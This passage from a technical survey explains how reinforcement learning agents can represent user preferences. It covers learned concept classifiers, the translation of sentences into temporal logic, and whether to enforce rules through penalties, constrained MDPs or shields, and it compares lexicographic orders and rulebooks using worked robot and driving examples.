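*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a short program for each such concept. The program takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network then learns its own version of the concept. Training rewards the network for improving the agent's score and penalises it for differing from the program. This penalty can fade over time.

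The table shows average scores in simplified, enemy-free versions of the two games. The ranges cover two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model's program, refined through play | 3,540–3,625 | 874–981 |
| Language model's program, unchanged | 910–1,112 | 559–783 |
| Learned from the game's rewards alone | 1,280 | 953 |

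The combination nearly matched the human expert in both games. In Seaquest, though, the rewards alone worked almost as well, so the language model made a large difference only in Kangaroo. Both language models are old, and newer ones might write programs that need less refinement.

The results were less consistent in the full games. In Kangaroo, the agent with refined concepts from Claude had the highest score but reached the goal only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent with the expert's concepts. In Seaquest, only the agents with refined concepts ever rescued all the divers.

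The rewards can also distort a concept. Shindo and colleagues found versions of "on the ladder" that responded mainly to the top platform, probably because the reward for reaching the top was so large. Without the language model's guidance, the network can also swap "left" and "right". Such errors typically arose when the penalty for differing from the program was too weak.

This is a bigger problem for preferences than for the concepts in these games. "Left of the ladder" helps the agent decide where to go, so a version that improves the score is usually better. The word `storage` is meant to keep the robot away from something it is rewarded for. If training on the delivery reward could change the `storage` classifier, the robot would get more reward when the classifier missed the cell with the broken ladder, so training would encourage that error. A classifier for a forbidden area should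 therefore learn from the user's labels and stay fixed while the robot trains.

GRAIL requires no input from the user, but the designer has to choose the list of concepts. The system also reads object positions from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera could not do.

### Words without a fixed boundary

Some words have no single correct classifier because their meaning depends on the user or the occasion. An inspection robot may have to read a meter from close up in an emergency, while a more distant look is enough on a routine round. *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2025) makes the threshold for when a word applies an input to the policy. For example, `read_meter` is true if the robot sees the meter from a distance of at most c. The robot trains with many values of c,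 so an operator can later change c without retraining the robot. The operator only chooses a number, but a designer must first decide what that number measures.

A user who wants a robot to walk "more softly" can't be expected to give a number, so Guan and colleagues let users ask for more or less of an attribute. Developers first rank clips by softness, and a network learns to give each clip a softness score. A second network learns a reward function that favours behaviour close to any chosen target score. The system then finds the user's target by binary search, using each request for "more" or "less" to narrow the range of possible scores.

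The researchers chose 20 target behaviours for each of four simulated tasks. An attempt succeeded if the result came close enough to the target. The tolerance divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels. Two versions of the scoring method reached the target in 80% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and successful attempts averaged 2.5 to 6.4 corrections. Comparing pairs of clips also worked every time for walking and changing lanes, but took an average of 85 answers for walking and 162 for changing lanes. This method succeeded in only 5% of attempts to make a simulated snake move in a particular style, even with a limit of 500 answers.

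Guan and colleagues also tested a method that learns to make one small change at a time instead of using the scores. It can take in new attributes more easily but was less reliable, with success rates between 55% and 95%.

Both methods had trouble with extreme requests, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one case, the system raised its target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer and the search got stuck. The softness and step-size scores were accurate even at the extremes, so the problem was the reward function meant to produce the matching behaviour.

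These corrections suit preferences about degree. They are a poor way to state a prohibition, because telling the robot to enter storage "less" does not tell it to stay out.

### From a sentence to a formula

Most users would rather write a sentence than a formula. In *RESTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, LLaMA 3-8B, to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic. They first trained it on pairs of sentences and formulas, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for including the right propositions, preserving the meaning, keeping the formula to a suitable length and matching a reference formula.

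On two test sets, the model's formula accuracy was 68.4% and 59.9%. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 47.3% and 22.6%. Formula accuracy measures how well the output matches the reference piece by piece, not the share of sentences translated correctly. A correct formula can lose points if it is written differently from the reference. Today's language models would probably outperform every system in this comparison.

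With reinforcement learning, the model made fewer mistakes of all four kinds that Fang and colleagues counted. In 100 formulas, they found 15 errors in operators (compared with 39 without reinforcement learning), 18 in numbers (compared with 27), 6 in propositions (compared with 19) and 14 cases of unnecessary material (compared with 22).

Two examples from the model without reinforcement learning show how a small translation error can change a rule. One sentence said that a signal "remains" below 0.3 for a certain period. The model translated "remains" as "eventually", which made the rule too weak, because a signal that dipped below 0.3 for only a moment would satisfy it. The other sentence said that a car should brake if its rear radar detects an obstacle and it is in reverse gear. The model left out the gear condition, which made the rule too strict, because the car would also have to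 brake for obstacles behind it while driving forward. Both formulas are grammatically valid, so a program that checks only grammar would accept them.

The user therefore has to write a clear sentence and notice if the translation is wrong. During training, the system turns each formula back into simple English to check its meaning. Showing the user this English version would be an easy way to check the translation, and probably a better one than showing a formula that the user might misread.

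Even after an instruction is correctly translated into a formula, the agent must still connect the formula's words to what it observes. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn instructions such as "Do not pass through plants and printers" into rules that a program enforces while the agent acts. In the paper's example, an agent learns to deliver coffee in an office with plants, then moves to an office that also has printers. The language model can add printers to the rule straight away. But the system relies on an existing function to convert the agent's raw observations into propositions, so a robot with only a camera would still need someone to teach it what a printer looks like.

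## Should breaking a preference be penalised, capped or blocked?

The choice depends on how much the user minds a violation and how much the designer knows about the environment. A penalty lowers the agent's reward for each violation. A cap limits violations on average. A shield blocks actions that are too likely to lead to a violation.

### Putting a price on storage

PRESCA, the system of Soni and colleagues, uses a penalty of 2 for each visited state that its classifier labels as storage. With 1 for the delivery and the extra 2 for the broken ladder, the storage route earns 3 − 2k if the robot spends k states in storage, while the planks route earns 1. (This ignores step costs and discounting.)

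| Storage states visited (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage route | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Planks route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot is in storage for only one state, the options tie, and the step costs would settle the tie in favour of the shorter route. With two or more states in storage, going there is worse. Getting the broken ladder takes at least two, because the robot is in storage when it reaches the ladder and still there after picking it up. A penalty of 2 is therefore enough in this task.

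The penalty would be too small if the other rewards were larger. With an extra 10 for the broken ladder, a robot that spent four states in storage would still earn 11 − 8 = 3, so it would go in. Soni and colleagues state that their method relies on the penalty being large enough.

A penalty can also be too large for what the user wants. Suppose the user would rather have a ladder from storage than no ladder at all, and the penalty per storage state is c. With step costs included, the 14-step storage route earns 2.937 − 4c and the 20-step planks route earns 0.910, so the robot chooses planks if c is above about 0.51. On a map without planks, it still fetches the ladder from storage if 2.937 − 4c is above 0, so c must be below about 0.73. PRESCA's penalty of 2 is far above this range and works as a ban. Without the extra reward of 2 for the broken ladder, the range would be about 0.007 to 0.23,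 which doesn't overlap with the first range even though the user wants the same thing.

Chance makes the opposite failure, an agent that does nothing, more likely. Suppose the only way to a goal worth 1 carries a 10% risk of slipping into a forbidden state, which ends the run and brings a penalty of 20. An agent that tries earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, while one that does nothing earns 0, so the optimal agent never tries. Any penalty above 9 has this effect, but a designer who doesn't know the slip probability can't work out that number. In the crossroads task of Brorholt and colleagues, by contrast, even a strong penalty failed to keep the agent off the risky road.

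### Limiting the average

A designer who knows how many violations are acceptable can state that number directly. A *constrained MDP* is an MDP with a separate cost function C and a limit d. The agent looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ d

E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. For the ladder robot, the cost could be 1 for each state in storage and 0 otherwise. The designer does not change the rewards.

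The usual training method turns the limit back into a penalty but adjusts its size automatically. The agent trains on the reward R − λC, where λ is called the multiplier. After each batch of runs, the training program compares the average cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d))

The number η controls the size of the adjustment. The penalty for violations rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below it.

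Suppose the ladder robot may visit one storage state per run on average, and η is 0.1. For simplicity, assume there is no discounting and the robot finds the best route for the current λ in each batch. It switches to planks when λ is above 0.507. A batch on the storage route visits four storage states per run and raises λ by 0.3, while a batch on the planks route visits none and lowers λ by 0.1.

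| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Route | storage | storage | planks | storage | planks | planks | planks | storage |

From the fourth batch on, the robot enters storage in one batch out of four, so its average cost equals the limit. But each policy either always enters storage or never does, so the finished robot's behaviour depends on when training stops. Practical algorithms adjust the policy more gradually, which makes these swings smaller but may not remove them.

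The best policy under this cap chooses at random on each run, with a 25% chance of taking the storage route. It earns about 1.42 on average, compared with 0.91 for always using planks. More generally, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when the probability of breaking a rule is capped, under standard conditions, there is an optimal policy that chooses at random, at the start of a run, between at most two deterministic policies. Their proof counts 1 for the step that first breaks the rule, so the expected total equals the probability of a violation.

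A cap permits occasional violations, and an agent that can gain from them will use up its allowance. If the probability of a violation is capped at 0.05, one run in twenty may break the rule. If the cost instead counts each step in a storage state, one long visit can be offset by many runs without any. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) considers such limits inappropriate for many highly safety-critical uses because they hold only in expectation. It also argues that discounting distorts the costs. With γ = 0.95, a violation 50 steps into a run counts 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, as much as an immediate one.

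A limit of zero rules out violations in theory, but it also means the update rule can never lower λ, so each accidental violation during training permanently raises the penalty. If some risk is unavoidable, the agent eventually has the same reason to do nothing as under a penalty of 20. The agent also has to break the rule in training before λ starts to rise.

### Removing the action

A shield works on actions instead of rewards. Pranger and Könighofer describe the calculation, which a program carries out before training:

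1. For each state, find the lowest probability V(s) of ever breaking the rule from there. This is 1 in a forbidden state. In any other state, it is the smallest value of Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) over the available actions, where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.
2. For each action, compute risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′). This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible.
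3. Allow the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

Suppose the ladder robot is walking along the edge of the storage area on a wet floor. If it moves forward, it has a 10% chance of sliding into storage and a 90% chance of reaching a cell from which it can always avoid storage. The risk of moving forward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield removes "move forward", and the robot has to turn away first.

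In the original task, moves never fail, so blocking removes only the one step that would take a robot from outside storage into it. The robot can then never collect the extra 2 for the broken ladder, so nobody has to choose a penalty, and the planks route is the best one left.

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that can handle such a list. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice, for example with braking. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias learning because the environment responds to the replacement action instead of the one the agent chose.

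The calculation requires transition probabilities only for the features that matter to the rule. For the storage rule, these are the robot's cell and direction, so the model has 196 states instead of 784. The reduction is much larger in a version of Pac-Man used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins. Their shield leaves out the coins and needs only 4,624 states. The designer also has to translate the agent's observations into states of the model. If the observations are images, this again requires a classifier.

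When another actor's behaviour is unknown, the shield can be based on the worst thing that actor could do. Pranger and Könighofer used such a shield, with a threshold of 0, in the task with the patrolling opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent.

When every available action is above the risk threshold, the pre-shield of Pranger and Könighofer allows only the least risky actions. Brorholt and colleagues also allow actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. In both cases the agent can still act, but the threshold no longer limits its risk.

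### Small risks add up

A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If the agent takes a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once, yet a shield with a threshold of 1% allows all of those steps. This is because the shield calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will behave safely afterwards, and does not count the risks the agent has already taken.

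*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves with a small example that a shield that does limit total risk must sometimes interfere with an agent that was already within the limit. Chance sends a robot to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and one that certainly breaks the rule, and the user accepts violations in half of all runs. A robot that breaks the rule in only one of the rooms is therefore within the limit. But the shield's decision depends only on which room the robot is in. If it allows the violation in both rooms, a robot may break the rule on every run. If it blocks the violation in either room, it interferes with a robot that breaks the rule only there.

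Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around this by making the agent divide its risk in advance. Each run starts with a *violation budget*, here 50%, and the agent assigns part of it to each possible next state. It could give room 1 a budget of 100% and room 2 a budget of 0%, or the reverse, as long as the average stays within 50%. The shield uses these budgets to determine which violation to allow. They prove, under mild assumptions, that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit, and that the shield reduces the agent's return little or not at all compared with the best policy within the limit.

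The extra decisions make learning harder. Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield, an earlier shield with such a budget, to a simpler shield of their own. Both shields had the true probabilities. The simpler shield had a higher return on all four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid with bombs. Both kept to the limits apart from small deviations.

### Learning the risks

Until recently, most shields required someone to supply the transition probabilities. Three approaches from 2026 instead estimate the risks from data, each under different assumptions.

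Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their system counts how often each transition occurs during training, uses the counts to estimate a range for each probability, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 runs. Suppose the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30%, and the user accepts at most 20%. The default, cautious shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it.

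A cautious shield can prevent the agent from gathering the data that would show an action to be safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, so it can break the rule during training. When Brorholt and colleagues instead restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

In the crossroads task, the adaptive shield led the agent to the safe road, with no unsafe runs. In the gravity task, it reduced unsafe runs from nearly all to about 4%, but the agent earned a reward of 8.27, less than half of what it earned at a similar level of risk with a shield based on the true probabilities. In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, the shield did not help, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, compared with 7.3% without a shield. The other aircraft moved at random, so the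 system needed more data to estimate its behaviour, and the shield often had to fall back on the least risky actions.

The results also depend heavily on how many steps the shield looks ahead. These are the figures for the gravity task:

| Steps of lookahead | 6 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 24.61 | 22.16 | 19.36 | 8.27 | 1.24 |
| Unsafe runs | 47.1% | 21.5% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

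At the crossroads, the agent took the safe road when the shield looked ahead 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road, just as it did without a shield. A shield with too short a lookahead can therefore appear to work without preventing anything.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect their data before training, in a simulator that lets them try each action in each state many times. They then build a shield for the worst probabilities consistent with the data. If a robot has not slipped in 100 attempts, a standard 95% interval includes slip probabilities up to 3.6%, falling to about 0.4% after 1,000 attempts without a slip. The paper's intervals are wider because the 95% confidence must hold for all transitions at once.

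The experiments compared this worst-case shield with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. With small and moderate samples, the shield that used exact estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety. The worst-case shield met the requirement but earned less until it had more data. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The experiments used 15 test runs for each measurement and three repetitions, which is too few to verify a limit such as 99% directly, so confidence in that limit comes mainly from the proof.

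Goodall and Belardinelli's system, RECREG, can work without prior knowledge of the transitions. It trains two policies together, one to do the task and one only to avoid violations. When the first policy proposes an action, RECREG estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes that action and then hands control to the second policy. If the risk is too high, the second policy acts instead, and the first is trained to treat the rejected action as worth nothing.

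A designer can limit the total risk by dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps. A limit of 5% over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step, which is usually stricter than necessary. RECREG can instead deduct only the risk the agent takes at each step and carry the rest forward. If the probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first training run. If they have to be estimated, it holds only once the estimates are good enough, and the proof assumes that any serious danger appears within a fixed number of steps.

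### The same tasks under all three

Goodall and Belardinelli also provide the most direct comparison of the three mechanisms. The table shows six of their tasks, with the permitted share of violating runs in brackets. Each cell gives the return, then the share of runs that broke the rule, averaged over the last 100 training runs and ten repetitions. Bold marks agents with a penalty, cap or shield that stayed within the limit. The penalty has a fixed size, the cap uses PPO with an adjustable multiplier, and the shield is the version of RECREG that learns no model of the environment.

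| Task | Reward only | Penalty | Cap | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming (4%) | −0.02, 100% | **−22.29, 2.5%** | **−24.96, 1.0%** | **−21.73, 3.9%** |
| Bridge crossing (5%) | 0.30, 63.2% | **1.00, 0.2%** | **0.00, 4.1%** | **1.00, 0.2%** |
| Bridge crossing 2 (1%) | 0.99, 1.4% | 0.41, 1.5% | 0.69, 2.1% | **0.67, 0.5%** |
| Colour world (5%) | 1.00, 100% | **1.00, 0.2%** | **1.00, 2.6%** | **0.91, 0.4%** |
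| Colour bomb 2 (1%) | 32.70, 100% | 20.48, 12.3% | 21.43, 6.2% | 21.36, 2.0% |
| Mini Pacman (1%) | 0.99, 60.4% | 0.93, 11.7% | 0.98, 10.9% | 0.91, 10.6% |

The shield stayed within the limit on four tasks, while the penalty and the cap each did so on three. The simple penalty did better than its reputation suggests, matching the shield on the first bridge task and beating it in the colour world. Limits of 1% were much harder to meet with all three methods.

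On the first bridge task, the capped agent earned nothing, and neither did two other capped agents that Goodall and Belardinelli tested. They had probably learned to meet the cap by staying off the bridge, and so never reached the goal. They didn't need to avoid the bridge to meet the cap, because other agents crossed it with almost no violations.

In Mini Pacman, the shield's performance depended heavily on the information available to it. With the true probabilities, RECREG had a return of 0.995 and broke the rule in 0.3% of runs. With a learned model, it broke the rule in 1.6% of runs and its return fell to 0.06. Without a model, its return was 0.91, but it broke the rule in more than 10% of runs.

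The ranking changes again when agents learn from images. In one simulated driving task, an agent with no rule had a return of 17.4 and a violation rate of 8.4%. A cap reduced these to 11.2 and 4.4%, and RECREG reduced them to 7.6 and 0.4%. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that fluctuating penalties made it harder for the capped agent to avoid violations. In the game Seaquest, the rule was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The capped agent scored 580 and the shielded agent scored 2,700, with similarly low violation rates. These tests used a shield with a fixed risk threshold of 1% per step, so the proof about total risk does not apply to them.

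### Mild wishes, firm limits and bans

A penalty suits a mild preference because the user would give it up for something else, and the designer can ask how much. Suppose the user would accept up to 20 extra steps to keep the robot out of storage. If each step reduces the reward by 0.0045, the robot should lose 0.09 when it first enters. If storage offers no bonus, the robot then behaves as the user asked and still fetches the broken ladder when there are no planks. Applying the penalty once per run also keeps the total from depending on how long the robot stays. If the user would not accept any trade, the designer needs a hard rule or a strict order of priorities, because no finite penalty expresses that preference in every environment.

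A cap suits a firm limit on something that matters in aggregate, such as the average noise of a fleet of delivery robots, where one loud trip does little harm. The designer should train the agent in a simulator, because it may exceed the limit while training is still adjusting λ, and then measure the finished policy on new runs. When the limit applies to the chance of a serious violation, a shield with a risk budget is better if there is a reliable model or enough data.

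An absolute ban requires a shield with a threshold of 0. This works only if the robot starts somewhere from which it can avoid the forbidden states with certainty. The ladder robot can walk along the edge of storage on a dry floor, but it has to keep its distance on a slippery one. If the floor is slippery and the only corridor runs past the storage door, the user should decide before the robot sets off whether to give up the delivery or accept some risk. Even with a threshold of 0, the shield does not block a step into a storage cell that the classifier fails to recognise.

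## What should the agent do when preferences conflict?

The agent should follow the user's priorities, but some users' priorities are stricter or more complete than others'. If one preference always comes first, the agent can rank policies by that preference and use the others only to break ties. If the user would accept a small loss on the first preference, the agent also needs to know how much loss is acceptable. If the user has not ranked some of the outcomes, several policies can be equally defensible, and someone still has to choose among them.

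### One wish before all others

A *lexicographic order* works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. For the ladder robot, the designer can compare policies by two numbers, the chance of staying out of storage and the chance of delivering the ladder. Which number comes first determines what the robot does when the wishes conflict:

| First priority | Second priority | Map with planks | Map without planks |
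|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of storage | Deliver | uses planks | delivers nothing |
| Deliver | Stay out of storage | uses planks | fetches the broken ladder |

Only a narrow range of penalty values produced the behaviour in the second row. The lexicographic order doesn't need a penalty value and gives the same result on maps with other distances and rewards.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives this kind of order from assumptions about what the user wants. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms but drops continuity, which requires that for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that utilities can still represent preferences that satisfy the other three axioms, but each utility may be a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

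Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called *Safety First*, which fixes the length at two. It describes an outcome o† so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble that excludes it:

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q for all safe gambles p and q and every ε > 0

The symbol ≺ means "is worse than". Suppose o† is entering storage, and the user prefers a quick delivery to a slow one. A gamble between a quick delivery and entering storage is worse than a slow delivery if there is any chance of storage, and better if there is none. No probability of storage makes the two equally good, so continuity fails.

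The resulting utility is (0, u) for a safe outcome, where u is an ordinary utility, and (−1, 0) for the violation outcome o†. The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of a violation. The agent minimises that probability and uses the utility of the safe runs only to choose between policies that are equally risky.

### Why no penalty is large enough

Suppose the robot can earn 0.937 on a fast route past the storage area, or 0.910 on a slow route that never goes near it. On the fast route, it slips into storage with probability p. If the penalty for a slip is M, the fast route is worth 0.937 − pM, so the robot takes it whenever p is below 0.027/M. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. The robot accepts any risk below 27 in a million when the penalty is 1,000, and any risk below 27 in a billion when the penalty is a million.

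A large penalty can still work in one known environment, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that whenever two deterministic policies differ in risk, they differ by at least 0.001, and that their returns never differ by more than 1. A penalty above 1,000 then always outweighs the difference in return. But the designer has to know the smallest nonzero difference in risk, which may be smaller in another environment.

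For tasks with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that earlier events don't change how the user ranks what comes next. If r(e) is the reward for the current step and the rest of the run has utility (u₁, u₂), the whole run has utility

(u₁, (1 + u₁) r(e) + γu₂)

Here 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. If there is a 10% chance of a violation later, a reward of 5 now counts as only 4.5, because a run that ends in a violation has value (−1, 0) no matter how much reward the agent collected before it. Nothing after the violation counts either, so a robot that has slipped into storage has no reason to leave or to finish the delivery, although most users would want it to do both.

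### Strict priority compared with a cap

The best policy for a constrained MDP may have to choose at random, as the capped ladder robot did. It can also depend on where the agent is likely to start.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a *lexicographic MDP*, an MDP whose rewards are lists compared in this way, has neither complication. Some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. They attribute the difference to the fact that a cap violates both the independence and continuity axioms, while a lexicographic order violates only continuity. The proof requires every number in the list to be discounted, so it doesn't directly cover the probability of safety above, which is not discounted.

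A cap of zero on risk and a strict (lexicographic) priority for safety lead to the same policy if the agent can avoid all risk. If it can't, no policy satisfies the cap, but the strict priority still selects the least risky policy.

### The price of strict priority

Under a strict order, the agent gives up any amount of the second objective for the smallest gain in the first. If moving carries a one-in-a-billion risk of slipping into storage, a robot that puts avoiding storage first never leaves its starting position. If it puts delivery first, it will enter storage to raise its chance of success from 98.0% to 98.1%. Few users would want either behavior. People who drive across town to save money on a television accept a slightly higher risk of a fatal crash, so even avoiding death seldom has strict priority in practice. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives nobody would trade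 off may be uncommon.

In a task with random outcomes, two policies rarely have exactly the same risk, so the second objective almost never affects the choice. A small error in the estimated risks can then determine which policy the agent chooses.

The usual remedy is to treat small differences as ties. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. A *slack* is relative to the best possible result, as in "at most 20% slower than the fastest route". A *threshold* is absolute, as in "within 30 minutes". With a threshold τ, the agent replaces each value v by min(v, τ), so exceeding τ brings no further benefit. If the ladder user sets the threshold for staying out of storage at 99.9%, policies that achieve 99.95% and 99.99% count as equal, and the agent chooses between them based on the delivery.

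### Thresholds are hard to learn

Researchers have adapted Q-learning to thresholds by keeping a separate table for each objective. At each step, the agent finds the actions acceptable for the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Tercan and Prabhu explain that the equation behind Q-learning doesn't hold for this problem, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy.

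One reason, which earlier researchers had found, is that the method ignores rewards the agent has already received. Suppose a delivery robot must arrive within 30 minutes and should use quiet streets if it can. From a certain junction, the quiet route takes another 15 minutes and the main road takes 10. The robot has time for the quiet route if it reaches the junction after 12 minutes, but not if it gets there after 18. The table has one entry for both cases, so the method compares only the remaining 15 minutes with the 30-minute limit and picks the quiet route every time. Adding the elapsed time to the state would solve this example.

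Tercan and Prabhu found that the method also fails on a very common type of task, in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route, as when a user has a goal and a preference about how to achieve it. The agent may never reach the goal. For example, if a delivery earns a reward of 1 without discounting, standing still is as good for the first objective as moving, because the robot can always deliver later. If the second objective penalises noise, it breaks the tie in favour of standing still at every step, so the robot waits forever.

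Slack has a similar problem because small concessions add up. If the agent may give up an amount x at each decision, it can lose up to x/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.95, a total slack of 0.2 allows only 0.01 per decision. Tercan and Prabhu report that slacks small enough to satisfy the theory are generally too small to accommodate users' preferences, and that some researchers use larger ones and give up the guarantee.

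One proposal is to adjust the policy directly instead of learning tables of values. Each update improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and the algorithm removes the part of the update that would harm more important objectives. Another option is to solve a series of constrained MDPs. The program first checks whether the agent can meet the most important threshold, then adds the next one, and continues until the agent can't meet all those added so far. If the agent can meet all the thresholds together, their order makes no difference.

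### Twelve traffic rules in one number

A self-driving car's rules can conflict. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle must stop or leave its lane. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car 12 rules in strict order of priority. Physical limits and avoiding collisions came first, followed by making way for ambulances. Keeping a safe distance, staying in lane and obeying the speed limit came later, and keeping to a schedule came last.

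The standard method optimises one rule at a time and forbids later steps from undoing earlier results. Halder and colleagues instead round each violation to a whole number and write the numbers side by side as a single score, with the most important rule on the left. One unit on the left outweighs everything to its right, just as 200 is more than 199. The first two rules are either satisfied or violated, so they take one binary digit each. The other ten have 32 levels and take five digits each, so the score fits into 52 binary digits. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise it.

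This is consistent with the result that no finite penalty is large enough, because rounding leaves only a finite number of levels and the planner scores one predicted trajectory at a time. If it averaged scores over random outcomes, lesser rules could again outweigh a small enough chance of a collision.

The test covered 1,750 traffic scenarios from a public collection called CommonRoad. The new method took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the standard method. The standard method found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Solutions may still have existed in those scenarios, because both methods searched by sampling trajectories, and the standard one discarded every sample that did worse on an earlier rule. Where the standard method did find a solution, the two methods produced plans of almost the same quality. The new method is still too slow for real driving,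 since the simulated car made a new plan after every 0.2 seconds of movement.

Rounding can also cause errors. In a small test with eight rules and coarse rounding, the planner violated the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. Finer rounding reduced such errors.

### Rules without a complete ranking

A designer may not be able to rank every rule against every other. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a priority order that can be incomplete, so two rules may have different ranks, the same rank, or no stated ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the standard comparison, in which a result x is at least as good as a result y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less.

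Suppose the ladder user also wants to keep the planks for a fence, and "avoid collisions" ranks above both "stay out of storage" and "leave the planks alone". A delivery with a collision is worse than either route without one. But without collisions, the planks route and the storage route both satisfy the higher rule and each violate a different lower rule, so neither is at least as good as the other.

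Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to uncertain situations. Each rule has its own measure of risk and an acceptable limit, and only risk above the limit counts. In the main test, a simulated car had to merge between two others on a highway. From highest to lowest priority, the rules were to avoid collisions, avoid forcing the car behind to brake hard, keep a three-second gap, and drive comfortably. For the first three rules, risk meant the average violation in the worst 5% or 10% of 200 simulated reactions by the other drivers.

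The first plan ignored the other cars. It exceeded the braking limit by 0.28 metres per second squared and the comfort limits by a combined 60%. The final plan met the first three rules and reduced the comfort excess to 40%. The search took about 50 milliseconds and roughly 370 risk evaluations. That time excludes the simulations, which a neural network would usually have to replace in practice. The limits were also generous. The gap rule counted as satisfied even if the gap averaged up to two seconds too short in the worst tenth of cases, which can leave a gap of about one second.

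To run the search, Wongpiromsarn first turned the rulebook into a complete order. This is always possible without contradicting any stated priority, and the best plan under the complete order is also optimal under the original rulebook. But different complete orders may have different best plans, so the designer who picks one is also deciding priorities that the rulebook left open.

### Outcomes without a complete ranking

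Users can also rank whole outcomes instead of rules. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, give two reasons why such a ranking may be incomplete. A robot may have to act before it has all of the user's preferences, for example because it has lost its connection, or the user may have no common standard for comparing the outcomes.

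In one example, a bee robot with a limited battery pollinates a garden. The owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another type of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two types of flower without starting with tulips both rank in between, but the owner can't compare them with each other. Rain and a bird can interrupt the robot, so it may be unable to guarantee the best outcome.

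A *preference automaton* reads a run step by step like the automata for formulas, but each state belongs to an outcome, and there are no accepting states. Arrows between the outcomes show which ones the user prefers. A later paper, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), builds the automaton automatically from temporal logic formulas and combines it with the MDP as before.

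The user has to list combinations explicitly. If the only stated preference is that visiting A is better than visiting B, a run that visits both counts the same as one that visits only A, because the comparison uses only the best formulas a run satisfies. A user who prefers visiting both to visiting only A has to add "visit A and B" as a separate, better outcome.

In a smaller example with made-up numbers, the ladder user can't decide whether a ladder made from the fence planks is better or worse than one from storage, but prefers either to no ladder. The robot fails on 10% of runs when it uses the planks and on 5% when it goes to storage.

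| Policy | Ladder from planks | Ladder from storage | No ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always planks | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Always storage | 0% | 95% | 5% |
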